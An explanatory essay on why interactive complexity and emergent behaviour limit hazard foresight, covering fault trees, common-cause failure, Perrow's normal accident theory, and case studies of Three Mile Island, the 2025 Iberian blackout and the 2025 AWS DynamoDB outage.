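# Interactive complexity and emergent behaviour as barriers to foreseeing hazards

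## What does it mean to foresee a hazard?

Safety engineering tries to keep technical systems, such as aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, from killing people or destroying things. Before anything has gone wrong, engineers study a design, list the ways it could do harm, and then change the design or add protection. How well this protects people depends on how complete the list is. Since the 1980s, a school of thought that began with the American sociologist Charles Perrow has held that for some systems the list will always have gaps, because their parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. Perrow called this property interactive complexity. How far it prevents people from foreseeing hazards depends a good deal on what "hazard" and "foresee" mean.

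Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, such as death, injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is an earlier state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Two aircraft that fly too close together are in a hazardous state even if they do not collide. Failure is a narrower term, which means that a part has stopped doing what its designers specified.

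A component can fail without causing an accident, as when one of two pumps stops and the other carries the load. A hazard can also arise when every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. An engineer who checked the car only for parts that might break would not have found this problem.

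### How engineers search for hazards

A hazard analysis is a structured search, before an accident, for the hazards of a system and the ways they could arise. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the system's components. Analysts list each component, every way it can fail, and what each failure would do to the system. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, give the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In this example, 90% of failures leave the circuit open, which does no harm because the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring the system down, and the analysts treat the remaining 5%, which are miscellaneous, as equally serious to be safe. The serious failures of both amplifiers add up to a probability of 0.0002 that a single fault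 stops the system. The analysis leaves out the case where both amplifiers fail open together, because FMEA considers faults one at a time.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) depends more on imagination. The method comes from the chemical industry, and a team from several disciplines carries it out over a series of meetings. In the University of Idaho's description, the team picks a component, notes what it should do, and combines a quantity such as flow with the guide words "more", "less", "none" and "reverse". For example, "none" and "flow" make "no flow". The team then looks for possible causes and consequences of that deviation, decides whether the existing protection is adequate, and moves on to the next guide word.

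To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards through its causes, and their causes, to basic events whose probabilities are known. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate joins them when all of them must occur. The finished tree gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. A cut set with only one member is usually a concern, because that single fault can cause the top event by itself.

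### A fault tree for two pumps

Suppose a plant needs cooling and has two pumps, either of which is enough. The top event is "cooling lost". An AND gate below it joins two basic events, the failure of each pump. If each pump fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of pump failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a power supply that they share. This is a common-cause failure: the failure of several supposedly independent parts through one shared cause. The simplest way to handle it is the beta factor model, which the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes in its handbook for risk analysts. The model splits each pump's failure probability Q into a shared part, βQ, and a separate part, (1 − β)Q. With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05:

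- Both pumps fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- The shared cause stops both: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Total: ≈ 0.000051

That is roughly one in 20,000, about 50 times the first answer. The corrected tree has an OR gate at the top, joining the old AND gate and the shared cause. The shared cause, which the first tree left out, accounts for 98% of the total risk. Refining the estimates for the individual pumps would not have revealed it.

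Adding a third pump hardly helps if the shared cause stops all three. The probability of losing all cooling is still about 0.00005, less than 2% lower than with two pumps. A calculation that assumes the pumps fail independently gives one in a billion, which is now too low by a factor of 50,000. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a similar case with three components, in which a shared cause accounts for only 1% of failures. The shared-cause term that an independent calculation leaves out is still 10,000 times the independent term.

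One strength of the model is that the value of β comes from records of past failures, so the analyst does not need to know what the shared cause will be. A manufacturing flaw, a maintenance error and a damp room all count towards the same percentage. But the records cover some interactions much better than others. The NRC mostly applies common-cause figures to duplicate parts within one system, because operators collect the data that way. In 1998, pump packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, although a plant has two kinds of drive partly so that the pumps will not fail together. The NRC's handbook still recommends against modelling such cases explicitly, because there are so few data that the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit. It recommends that analysts treat them as an uncertainty instead. That seems sensible,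 but it leaves a known type of interaction outside the calculated risk.

Stamatelatos and colleagues use "common cause" more narrowly, for shared causes that the tree does not show. They treat the power supply as an ordinary dependency if the analyst draws it as a separate event. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether somebody thought of the power supply while drawing the tree.

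Such dependencies are easy to miss in real designs. Leveson and Thomas describe how one of two airliner battery malfunctions in 2013 produced smoke. Valves should have opened to carry the smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered them.

### What "could not have been foreseen" can mean

After an accident, someone usually says that nobody could have foreseen it. This claim can mean three different things, which call for different remedies.

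In the strongest sense, an accident is unforeseeable if no analysis of the design would have predicted it, however much time and money went into the analysis. If some accidents are like this, better analysis will not prevent them, and the remaining options are to limit the damage, rely on people to react well, or not build the system.

A weaker meaning is that the accident could have been derived, but there were too many possibilities to check. Stamatelatos and colleagues analyse a fuel system with four valves, each of which can stick open or closed. That makes 8 single faults and 24 pairs, few enough to work through by hand. A hundred such valves would have 200 single faults, 19,800 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. An engineer could work through any one triple in a few minutes, but nobody has time for all of them or can tell in advance which one matters. The obstacle here is time, so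 faster computers or a better way of choosing where to look could help.

In the weakest sense, a hazard is unforeseen when somebody knew about it but the knowledge did not reach the people who could have used it, or reached them and changed nothing. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, summarises Barry Turner's theory that disasters incubate for a long time before they happen. The reasons Shaba's summary lists for organisations missing hazards include both complexity that hides them and inaction after people have noticed them. Of these two, only complexity is a limit on analysis. A more powerful method of analysis would do little about inaction, which is a management problem.

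One accident can combine several of these. On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after workers had replaced the catalyst. Operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid the designers assumed was inert. In dry spots, where too little liquid flowed to carry off the heat, the ethylbenzene reacted with the fresh catalyst and produced gas. An automatic device then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas in the reactor. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson calls the reactions unforeseen and finds that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels gave way.

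The reaction at Moerdijk was foreseeable in the sense that a laboratory test could have revealed it. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, tests in 1977 had shown the original catalyst to be inert to ethylbenzene, but the new one contained more active metals. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk* adds that several changes to the plant had also undermined the old assumption. Whether the new catalyst would react with ethylbenzene was one of many questions that the change of catalyst raised. A Shell plant of the same design in Nanhai, China, had already had a runaway reaction many hundreds of degrees hotter than the earlier estimates allowed for, but Leveson reports that nobody took it as a reason to reconsider the scenario.

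Hindsight bias makes it easy to put too many accidents in the unheeded category. As Leveson warns, everyone can see which piece of information was critical once the accident has happened. Beforehand, it may have been one report among hundreds of others that came to nothing, in which case the accident was closer to buried than to unheeded. To tell the two apart, we need some idea of how many similar warnings the organisation received, which accounts that start from the accident tend to leave out.

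### Four uses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes similar trouble, because people who write about accidents, complexity and AI use it for at least four things.

Leveson defines an emergent property as one that belongs to a whole system and arises from the interactions of its parts. Safety is the main example, since a valve may be unsafe only when it interacts with other equipment in a particular way. An emergent property in this sense need not be surprising. Fire is emergent because it takes fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition together, yet people often predict fires. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), relies on engineers being able to anticipate and control emergent properties.

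In the study of complex systems, "emergent" often describes large-scale behaviour that follows from the rules for the parts but that people can derive only by simulation. Calling behaviour emergent in this sense is a claim about how much work it takes to predict. Someone who runs an accurate simulation before the behaviour occurs in the real system has still foreseen it.

AI researchers may call a behaviour emergent when a neural network learned it from data and no programmer wrote it in. This sense of the word describes where the behaviour came from, so it too can apply to behaviour that everyone expected. For example, a network trained on a large amount of French text will predictably learn French grammar without anyone supplying the rules.

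Finally, "emergent" can just mean surprising. In this sense it describes the observer more than the system, because the same behaviour is no longer emergent the second time it happens, even though the system has not changed.

Arguments go wrong when they switch between uses of a term. In "Safety is an emergent property, so accidents are unpredictable," the premise means only that safety is a property of the whole system, and the conclusion needs a much stronger premise.

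### What a completeness claim asserts

A completeness claim is the claim that a hazard analysis has found every hazard, or every cause, that matters. Guidance on the methods comes close to making this claim. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, list identifying all deviations from intended functioning as an objective of HAZOP, and the UK Ministry of Defence gives as one of HAZOP's advantages that it "should identify all hazardous deviations". Leveson and Thomas, who are critical of the older methods, write that including software and human operators in STPA ensures that the analysis covers all potential causal factors. Others are more careful: GCI, a consultancy, cautions that a HAZOP cannot be guaranteed to find everything, and Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree contains only the faults that the analyst judged realistic.

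To claim that a list of hazards is complete is to claim that no hazard is missing from it. A long list is only weak evidence for that claim, and a single accident from an unlisted cause refutes it.

The words "that matters" are also important, because analysts have to set aside hazards that are too improbable to bother with. This is safe only if their probabilities are roughly right, and missing an interaction can lead them to dismiss a hazard they had already found. If analysts at the plant with two pumps ignored anything rarer than one in 100,000, they would drop loss of cooling from their list when they treated the pump failures as independent, but keep it when they included the shared power supply.

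Interactions also cause problems for the way traditional methods divide up the work. Leveson and Thomas argue that studying a system part by part succeeds only if the parts operate independently, behave the same in isolation as in the whole, are free of feedback loops, and interact in ways that can be examined pair by pair. Practitioners know about some of these limits and work around them. A fault tree cannot contain a loop, so where two systems send signals to each other, Stamatelatos and colleagues tell the analyst to cut the loop and count only the internal failures of the system at the other end. They say analysts also generally leave out errors of commission, in which an operator does something wrong rather than omitting a step, because it is hard to bound what the operator might do. HAZOP considers only what appears on the design drawings, according to GCI, and a ferry's drawings would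 not have included the anti-theft device in a rental car. GCI adds that many accidents have followed from small local modifications with unforeseen effects elsewhere.

An engineer can check that a list of components is complete by comparing it with the parts list, but has no similar record for checking a list of interactions.

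## What does normal accident theory claim?

Perrow worked out his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of a reactor core melted. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) he argued that better training, equipment and warnings could not rule out such accidents, because they grow out of the structure of the plant. He extended the argument to other industries in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), and later summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001). As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

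1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail.
2. Designers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with the failures they expect.
3. In a system with a lot of interactive complexity, two or more failures will occasionally interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Each may be trivial on its own, but together they get past the protection and mislead the operators.
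4. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that it has little slack or delay between its parts, the trouble spreads before anyone can understand it or cut it off.
5. So a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident of this kind, however well people run it.

Few engineers would dispute that parts fail or that designers plan for the failures they expect. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, in which "occasionally" could mean once a year or once in a million years. To support it, Perrow writes that accidents with several causes can happen in an almost limitless number of ways, so the nuclear industry trained its operators only for the accidents that designers had already planned for. The number of possible accidents is a good reason to expect gaps in any list of hazards, but it does not show that any particular accident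 was impossible to foresee through analysis.

### Complex and linear interactions

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of operations, or if people can easily see it even though nobody planned it. For example, if a crane's hook gives way while a load is hanging over a boiler, the operator can see that the load will hit the boiler, though nobody intended it to. Complex interactions are unfamiliar or hidden. They include connections that designers put in on purpose but that operators use so rarely that they forget about them.

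Parts can also interact just because they are close together. Perrow describes an oil tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, that scraped over a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut a gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. The designers had not intended the tank and the engine room to interact, and the crew had no reason to think that a slight bump would start a fire there.

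Perrow's encyclopedia article lists the marks of each kind of system, which in plainer words are:

| Complex system | Linear system |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts are far apart |
| Several parts depend on one shared component | Each part has its own connections |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems are separate |
| Substitutes are hard to find | Substitutes are easy to find |
| There are many feedback loops | There are few feedback loops |
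| Controls have several purposes and affect one another | Each control has one purpose |
| Operators infer what is happening from indirect readings | Operators can observe it directly |
| People understand the process only partly | People understand the process well |

The definition is nearly circular, because if complex interactions are the ones people do not expect, then complex systems produce unexpected interactions by definition. Most of the marks in the table avoid this problem, because an engineer can look for shared components or feedback loops before anything goes wrong. The last mark still has the problem, because it describes people's knowledge, which can change while the machine stays the same. Perrow accepts that this knowledge changes. He thinks many production processes started out complex and tightly coupled, and that people gradually found the unsuspected interactions and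 designed them out.

Perrow uses "complex" to describe how a system's parts interact, not how advanced the system is. He classes building F-16 fighters as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex. In his account, the difference between linear and complex systems is one of degree, because linear interactions predominate in every system and even the most complex systems have only a small number of complex interactions.

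### Coupling, and the chart of industries

Coupling depends on how much time and slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little spare material, equipment or staff. Designers have to provide buffers and substitutes in advance, because people will have few chances to improvise them during an emergency. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, change the order of the work, or improvise with what is available.

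A chemical plant is both complex and tightly coupled. It uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a problem can spread in both directions, and its reactions are almost instantaneous. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When one part fails, others will follow and may be impossible to stop, but engineers can understand what is happening. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A university is complex but loosely coupled. It has many unexpected interactions, but somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

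Perrow placed whole industries on a chart with these two dimensions:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways, some continuous processing such as drugs and bread | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, genetic engineering |
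| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, junior colleges, single-purpose agencies such as the post office | Universities, mining, research firms, agencies with several goals, military adventures |

Perrow expects normal accidents mainly in the top right cell. It is not always obvious where an industry belongs. John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls assembly lines tightly coupled because one stoppage halts the whole line, and Perrow lists mining among the linear systems elsewhere in his article.

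Coupling is also easy to misjudge in advance. Many people feared that computers would fail together at the start of 2000, when software that stored years as two digits might misread the date. Extensive repairs prevented much of the trouble, but Perrow noted that many small failures did occur and stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

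### Why "normal"?

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from an inherent property of the system, not because they are common. He thought them uncommon, even rare. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," as he put it. Far more accidents, even in the riskiest industries, are component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to others along a path the designers could expect. He considered those preventable and blamed production pressure and self-interested investigations for their recurrence.

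In the 1981 article, Perrow gave four characteristics of a normal accident. The warnings make sense only afterwards. The design and equipment fail in several ways. Operators do things that nobody regards as errors until someone works out what was happening. The failures have a far greater effect together than they would have had separately.

### How many fatal combinations are there?

Downer reconstructs Perrow's reasoning that an accident can be rare and still be inevitable if there are enough ways for it to happen. The odds against a particular set of trivial faults coinciding may be a billion to one, so an engineer would reasonably ignore that combination. But a system with millions of interacting parts allows billions of such combinations, so some are almost bound to occur.

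Putting rates on this shows how much it depends on the number of combinations. Suppose a plant has N combinations of faults that would each cause a disaster, and each combination has a probability p of occurring in a given year. The expected number of disasters a year is N × p. If the combinations occur independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). With p at one in a billion:

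- **A billion combinations:** one expected disaster a year, and a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.
- **A million combinations:** one expected disaster in a thousand years, and about a 4% chance of at least one during a plant's 40-year life.

Each combination is equally improbable in both cases, but nobody would run a plant with a billion of them. With a million, most plants would never have such an accident, although an industry with 400 plants could expect one every two and a half years. An accident can therefore be almost inevitable across an industry even though it is unlikely at any particular plant.

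Nobody has counted N for a real plant. The number of possible combinations is a poor guide to N because, in Perrow's words, "Most things that go wrong do not matter". An analyst cannot know whether ten or a hundred thousand of the 1.3 million triple faults in the earlier hundred-valve example are dangerous without working through them.

The probabilities will not all be equal either, and a few fairly likely combinations could add more risk than a billion very unlikely ones. This affects how much people can learn from accidents. Downer infers that exactly the same normal accident is very unlikely to happen twice and that engineers learn little from each one. If the risk were evenly spread over a billion combinations, preventing one would reduce the total by a billionth. But Perrow reports that Three Mile Island looked almost like a repeat of two earlier accidents at other plants, which would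 be very unlikely if every dangerous combination were that rare. At least some of the risk seems to have come from sequences that engineers could have learned about.

In 1981 Perrow skipped the counting and extrapolated from past accidents. American nuclear plants had had at least sixteen serious accidents or near-accidents before Three Mile Island, and he expected about sixteen more over the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25 reactor-years. This kind of estimate is more useful, but it does not separate normal accidents from other accidents.

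### The disasters Perrow leaves out

Perrow does not class three of the most famous disasters of the 1980s as system accidents: the gas leak that killed thousands of people around a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He excludes them because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes and could have avoided all three. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he also excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster, because the plant's owner had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He writes there that in a normal accident, everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway.

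This strict definition keeps the theory from excusing bad management, but it also makes the theory hard to test. After almost any accident, investigators can find somebody who did something wrong. Perrow himself complains that they search until they find something that can pass for an unheeded warning. Three Mile Island may not meet the definition either, because in his later account the people running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He answers that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. That may be true, but it is the claim the theory is trying to establish, so it cannot also be evidence for the theory.

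Perrow recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and he notes that two followed in the next three decades, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Because he blames both on management failures, the disasters support his pessimism about the nuclear industry more than his explanation of normal accidents.

Bhopal led Perrow to ask why catastrophes are so rare. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a similar disaster, and the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad. Those releases did not become catastrophes because the other conditions were missing. Perrow observes that a catastrophe needs a large amount of toxic or explosive material, the wrong wind or a spark, and people nearby who have had no warning. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, so few workers were on site and most of the townspeople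 were away shopping. The rarity of catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that plants seldom get into a hazardous state.

### When safety devices cause accidents

Perrow thinks adding more protection can make a system less safe, because every backup or alarm is another part that can interact with the others.

One of his examples comes from NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. Its equipment continually sent test messages to military command posts to confirm that the channels were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a 2 and then other numbers, and some command posts received word of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what their equipment was sending. The false alarm came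 from a safeguard meant to ensure that real alarms would get through. But redundancy also helped to end it, because the satellites and radars showed no missiles and the staff recognised within minutes that there was no attack.

In 1966, a safety feature damaged the Fermi-1 reactor in the United States. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, builders had added zirconium plates below the core late in construction, as protection in case the core melted. A piece broke off and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted (Touran, 2022).

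Backups also need something to manage them. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of an airliner that loses an engine. An electronic supervisor has to detect the failure, cut off the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up for the lost thrust, and any of the sensors and controls it uses can fail too. Engineers cannot solve this by giving every supervisor a backup, because the backups would need supervisors of their own. Confidence in redundancy can also lead people to disbelieve real failures. The aviation industry taught pilots to treat any sign that a Boeing 747 had lost all four engines as an instrument fault, because it thought such a loss was so unlikely. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean.

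The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the argument to people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. An extra component may introduce a fault that disables all the others, people may shirk because they assume somebody else is watching, and an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn saw some evidence of harmful side effects at American nuclear plants after 2001. But he pointed out that arguments like Sagan's show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

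The same is true of machines. In the earlier cooling example, a second pump cut the chance of losing all cooling from 0.001 to about 0.00005. To cancel that gain, the extra pipes and controls would have to create a new way of losing cooling with a probability of about 0.00095, making them nearly as unreliable as the pump. A third pump reduces the risk by less than one in a million, so a new interaction with even that probability would leave the plant less safe than before. Perrow's objection is weak against a first backup but much stronger against later ones.

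### Central or local control

Complexity and tight coupling also place conflicting demands on an organisation. If trouble spreads quickly, somebody who can see the whole system has to decide what to do, and everyone else has to follow orders at once. But if failures interact in unfamiliar ways, the orders and the manual may be wrong. The operators closest to the equipment are then most likely to work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act. A dam can manage with central control and a university with local control, but a nuclear plant needs both because it is complex and tightly coupled.

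Perrow thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, because designers and managers tend to prefer central control. He does describe some mixtures, such as the chemical plant operators in *Normal Accidents* who overrode a centralised automatic system to isolate parts of the plant and shut them down by hand. He admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to say what working in both ways costs, but he expects the problem to be expensive and continuous. If so, the dilemma is a serious burden for such plants but not strictly insoluble.

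### Redesign or abandon

Perrow's practical conclusion also depends on how much harm an accident could do. Where one accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas of land, he argues that society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with more linear interactions and looser coupling. He suggests, for example, moving plants away from cities and separating spent-fuel pools from nuclear reactors. He also recommends making owners bear the full cost of accidents. He considers risks to bystanders and future generations harder to justify than risks to operators. In the 2012 essay he favours dividing systems into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. He thinks existing nuclear plants cannot be divided this way and should close.

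Safer designs usually have drawbacks. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. In 1981 he argued that the United States could do without nuclear power because it had more than twice as much spare capacity in other power stations. Much of that capacity would have burned coal or oil, though, and pollution from those fuels kills people even when nothing goes wrong. A nuclear plant might be safer than its replacement if it had a disaster once in a thousand years, but certainly not if it had one every year. A government choosing between them would need to know how often accidents will happen, as well as that one will happen eventually.

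## What happened in accidents blamed on unforeseen interactions?

Detailed accounts of accidents at a nuclear plant, on a power grid and at a cloud computing company can be used to check Perrow's premise that small failures sometimes combine in a way nobody anticipated. In each case it helps to know how many separate things went wrong, whether people already knew about them, whether the combination had happened before or somebody had warned of it, and how long people had to act.

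### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water under high pressure, and a separate circuit of water carried the heat away. In Downer's account of the accident on 28 March 1979, moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water. A backup supply should have taken over, but somebody had left its valves closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed.

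Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have, but then stuck open. (Downer mistakenly says that the valve failed to open.) A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Meanwhile, the reactor was losing its cooling water through the open valve.

Emergency pumps started to replace the water. But steam forming lower in the system pushed water up past the gauge the operators relied on, so the gauge showed plenty of water when there was too little. The operators had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, so they cut back the pumps. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, the designers had not imagined that steam could mislead people this way. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control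 room worked out what was wrong, and the operators closed another valve to stop the leak, but more than half the core melted.

Perrow counts four failures, which in Downer's account are the filter, the backup valves, the relief valve and its indicator light. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device, evidently the light. Perrow thinks the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them on its own.

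Perrow's count of four is partly a matter of choice. It leaves out the operators' decision to cut back the pumps, because they were following their training. Yet the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the pumps had kept running. The count includes the closed backup valves, which the operators opened after eight minutes, although the commission thought this delay had added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome. The combination that destroyed the core was therefore smaller than Perrow's: a relief valve that stuck open, a gauge that misled the operators, and pumps that they cut back as a result.

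That smaller combination had occurred eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and when the operators saw the water level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it had little heat to remove and the core was not damaged. Early in 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote to colleagues that the same mistake at full power could leave the core uncovered, and proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident began.

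### The Iberian blackout, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 people from grid operators and regulators to find out why. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

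Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The power engineer Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* (2026) that a transmission line supplies a roughly constant amount but absorbs more when it carries more current, so a lightly loaded line pushes the voltage up. Conventional power stations can continuously adjust their reactive power to keep the voltage steady. But most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a "fixed power factor", which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

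In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth twice. Faulty controls at a solar plant caused the first swings, which began at 12:03. The second, which began at 12:19, followed a pattern that European operators knew well, in which Iberia swings against the eastern end of the grid. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, and the swings died down. But the lines now carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the swings.

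At 12:32 the voltage was still within the permitted range. The rest took less than a minute and a half:

- **12:32:00 to 12:32:48:** Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that this changed the balance of reactive power by about 100 MVAr, the unit in which engineers measure it.
- **12:32:57:** A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and 165 MVAr of absorption, more than it had lost through the whole of the earlier reduction.
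- **12:33:16 to 12:33:18:** Plants producing another 1,655 megawatts disconnected, around Badajoz and in several other areas.
- **12:33:19 to 12:33:24:** Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, their links to Morocco and France opened, and the system collapsed.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for its neighbours until they disconnected too. Automatic emergency schemes then cut off customers to make up for the lost generation. The schemes worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of power. Bialek points out that cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further.

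It is hard to say how many separate failures the blackout involved. Some companies broke the rules. Several conventional power stations gave the required voltage support less than 75% of the time, and protection systems disconnected some plants too early. But operating at a fixed power factor was normal under Spanish regulations, and so was switching shunt reactors by hand, which left operators no time to connect the remaining 42% of reactor capacity. Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so there was almost no margin between an acceptable voltage and one at which plants could disconnect.

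The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the combined circumstances went far beyond the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element. Like FMEA, the criterion covers only one fault at a time.

Parts of the sequence had happened before. *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, describes how the Iberian grid separated from the rest of Europe in July 2021 and high voltage disconnected more than a gigawatt of generation. On 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, abnormal voltages disconnected ten railway substations and an oil refinery, according to researchers at Comillas, a university in Madrid. Neither event led to a general blackout.

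### The Amazon Web Services outage, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to an "unlikely interaction" between two copies of the same program.

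Before a computer can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS keeps the directory entries up to date automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that specifies which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres and put the plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one of them fails. On 19 October they interacted as follows:

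1. One Enactor fell far behind while applying a plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and then started to delete plans that were many versions old.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main DynamoDB entry and replaced the newer plan with its own.
4. The clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the service in that region disappeared.

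The automation could not repair the damage. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained why in a talk, which Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* reproduces as an automatic transcript. Every update saved a pointer to the previous plan so that operators could return to it, and the code could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the Enactor, which had stopped working.

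Engineers found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 in the morning. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them because it depended on DynamoDB. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, and the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them. This overload sustained itself after DynamoDB had recovered, which makes it a metastable failure. AWS had no established procedure for it. After the engineers cleared the overload, a backlog of network updates left new machines without working connections. This caused automatic health checks to fail and take healthy equipment out of service. The main disruption lasted 14½ hours, until 2:20 in the afternoon, and about 12 of those hours came after the engineers had repaired the original fault.

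No hardware had broken, and the software ran as written, as it did when the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft was lost in 1999. Howard said that the designers had judged it harmless for an Enactor to install an out-of-date plan, because another update would soon replace it. They had never imagined a plan this old. Several of the parts that interacted were there for safety: the spare Enactors, the saved pointer to the previous plan, and the clean-up, which kept the directory from filling up with old records. The race was possible only because there was more than one Enactor.

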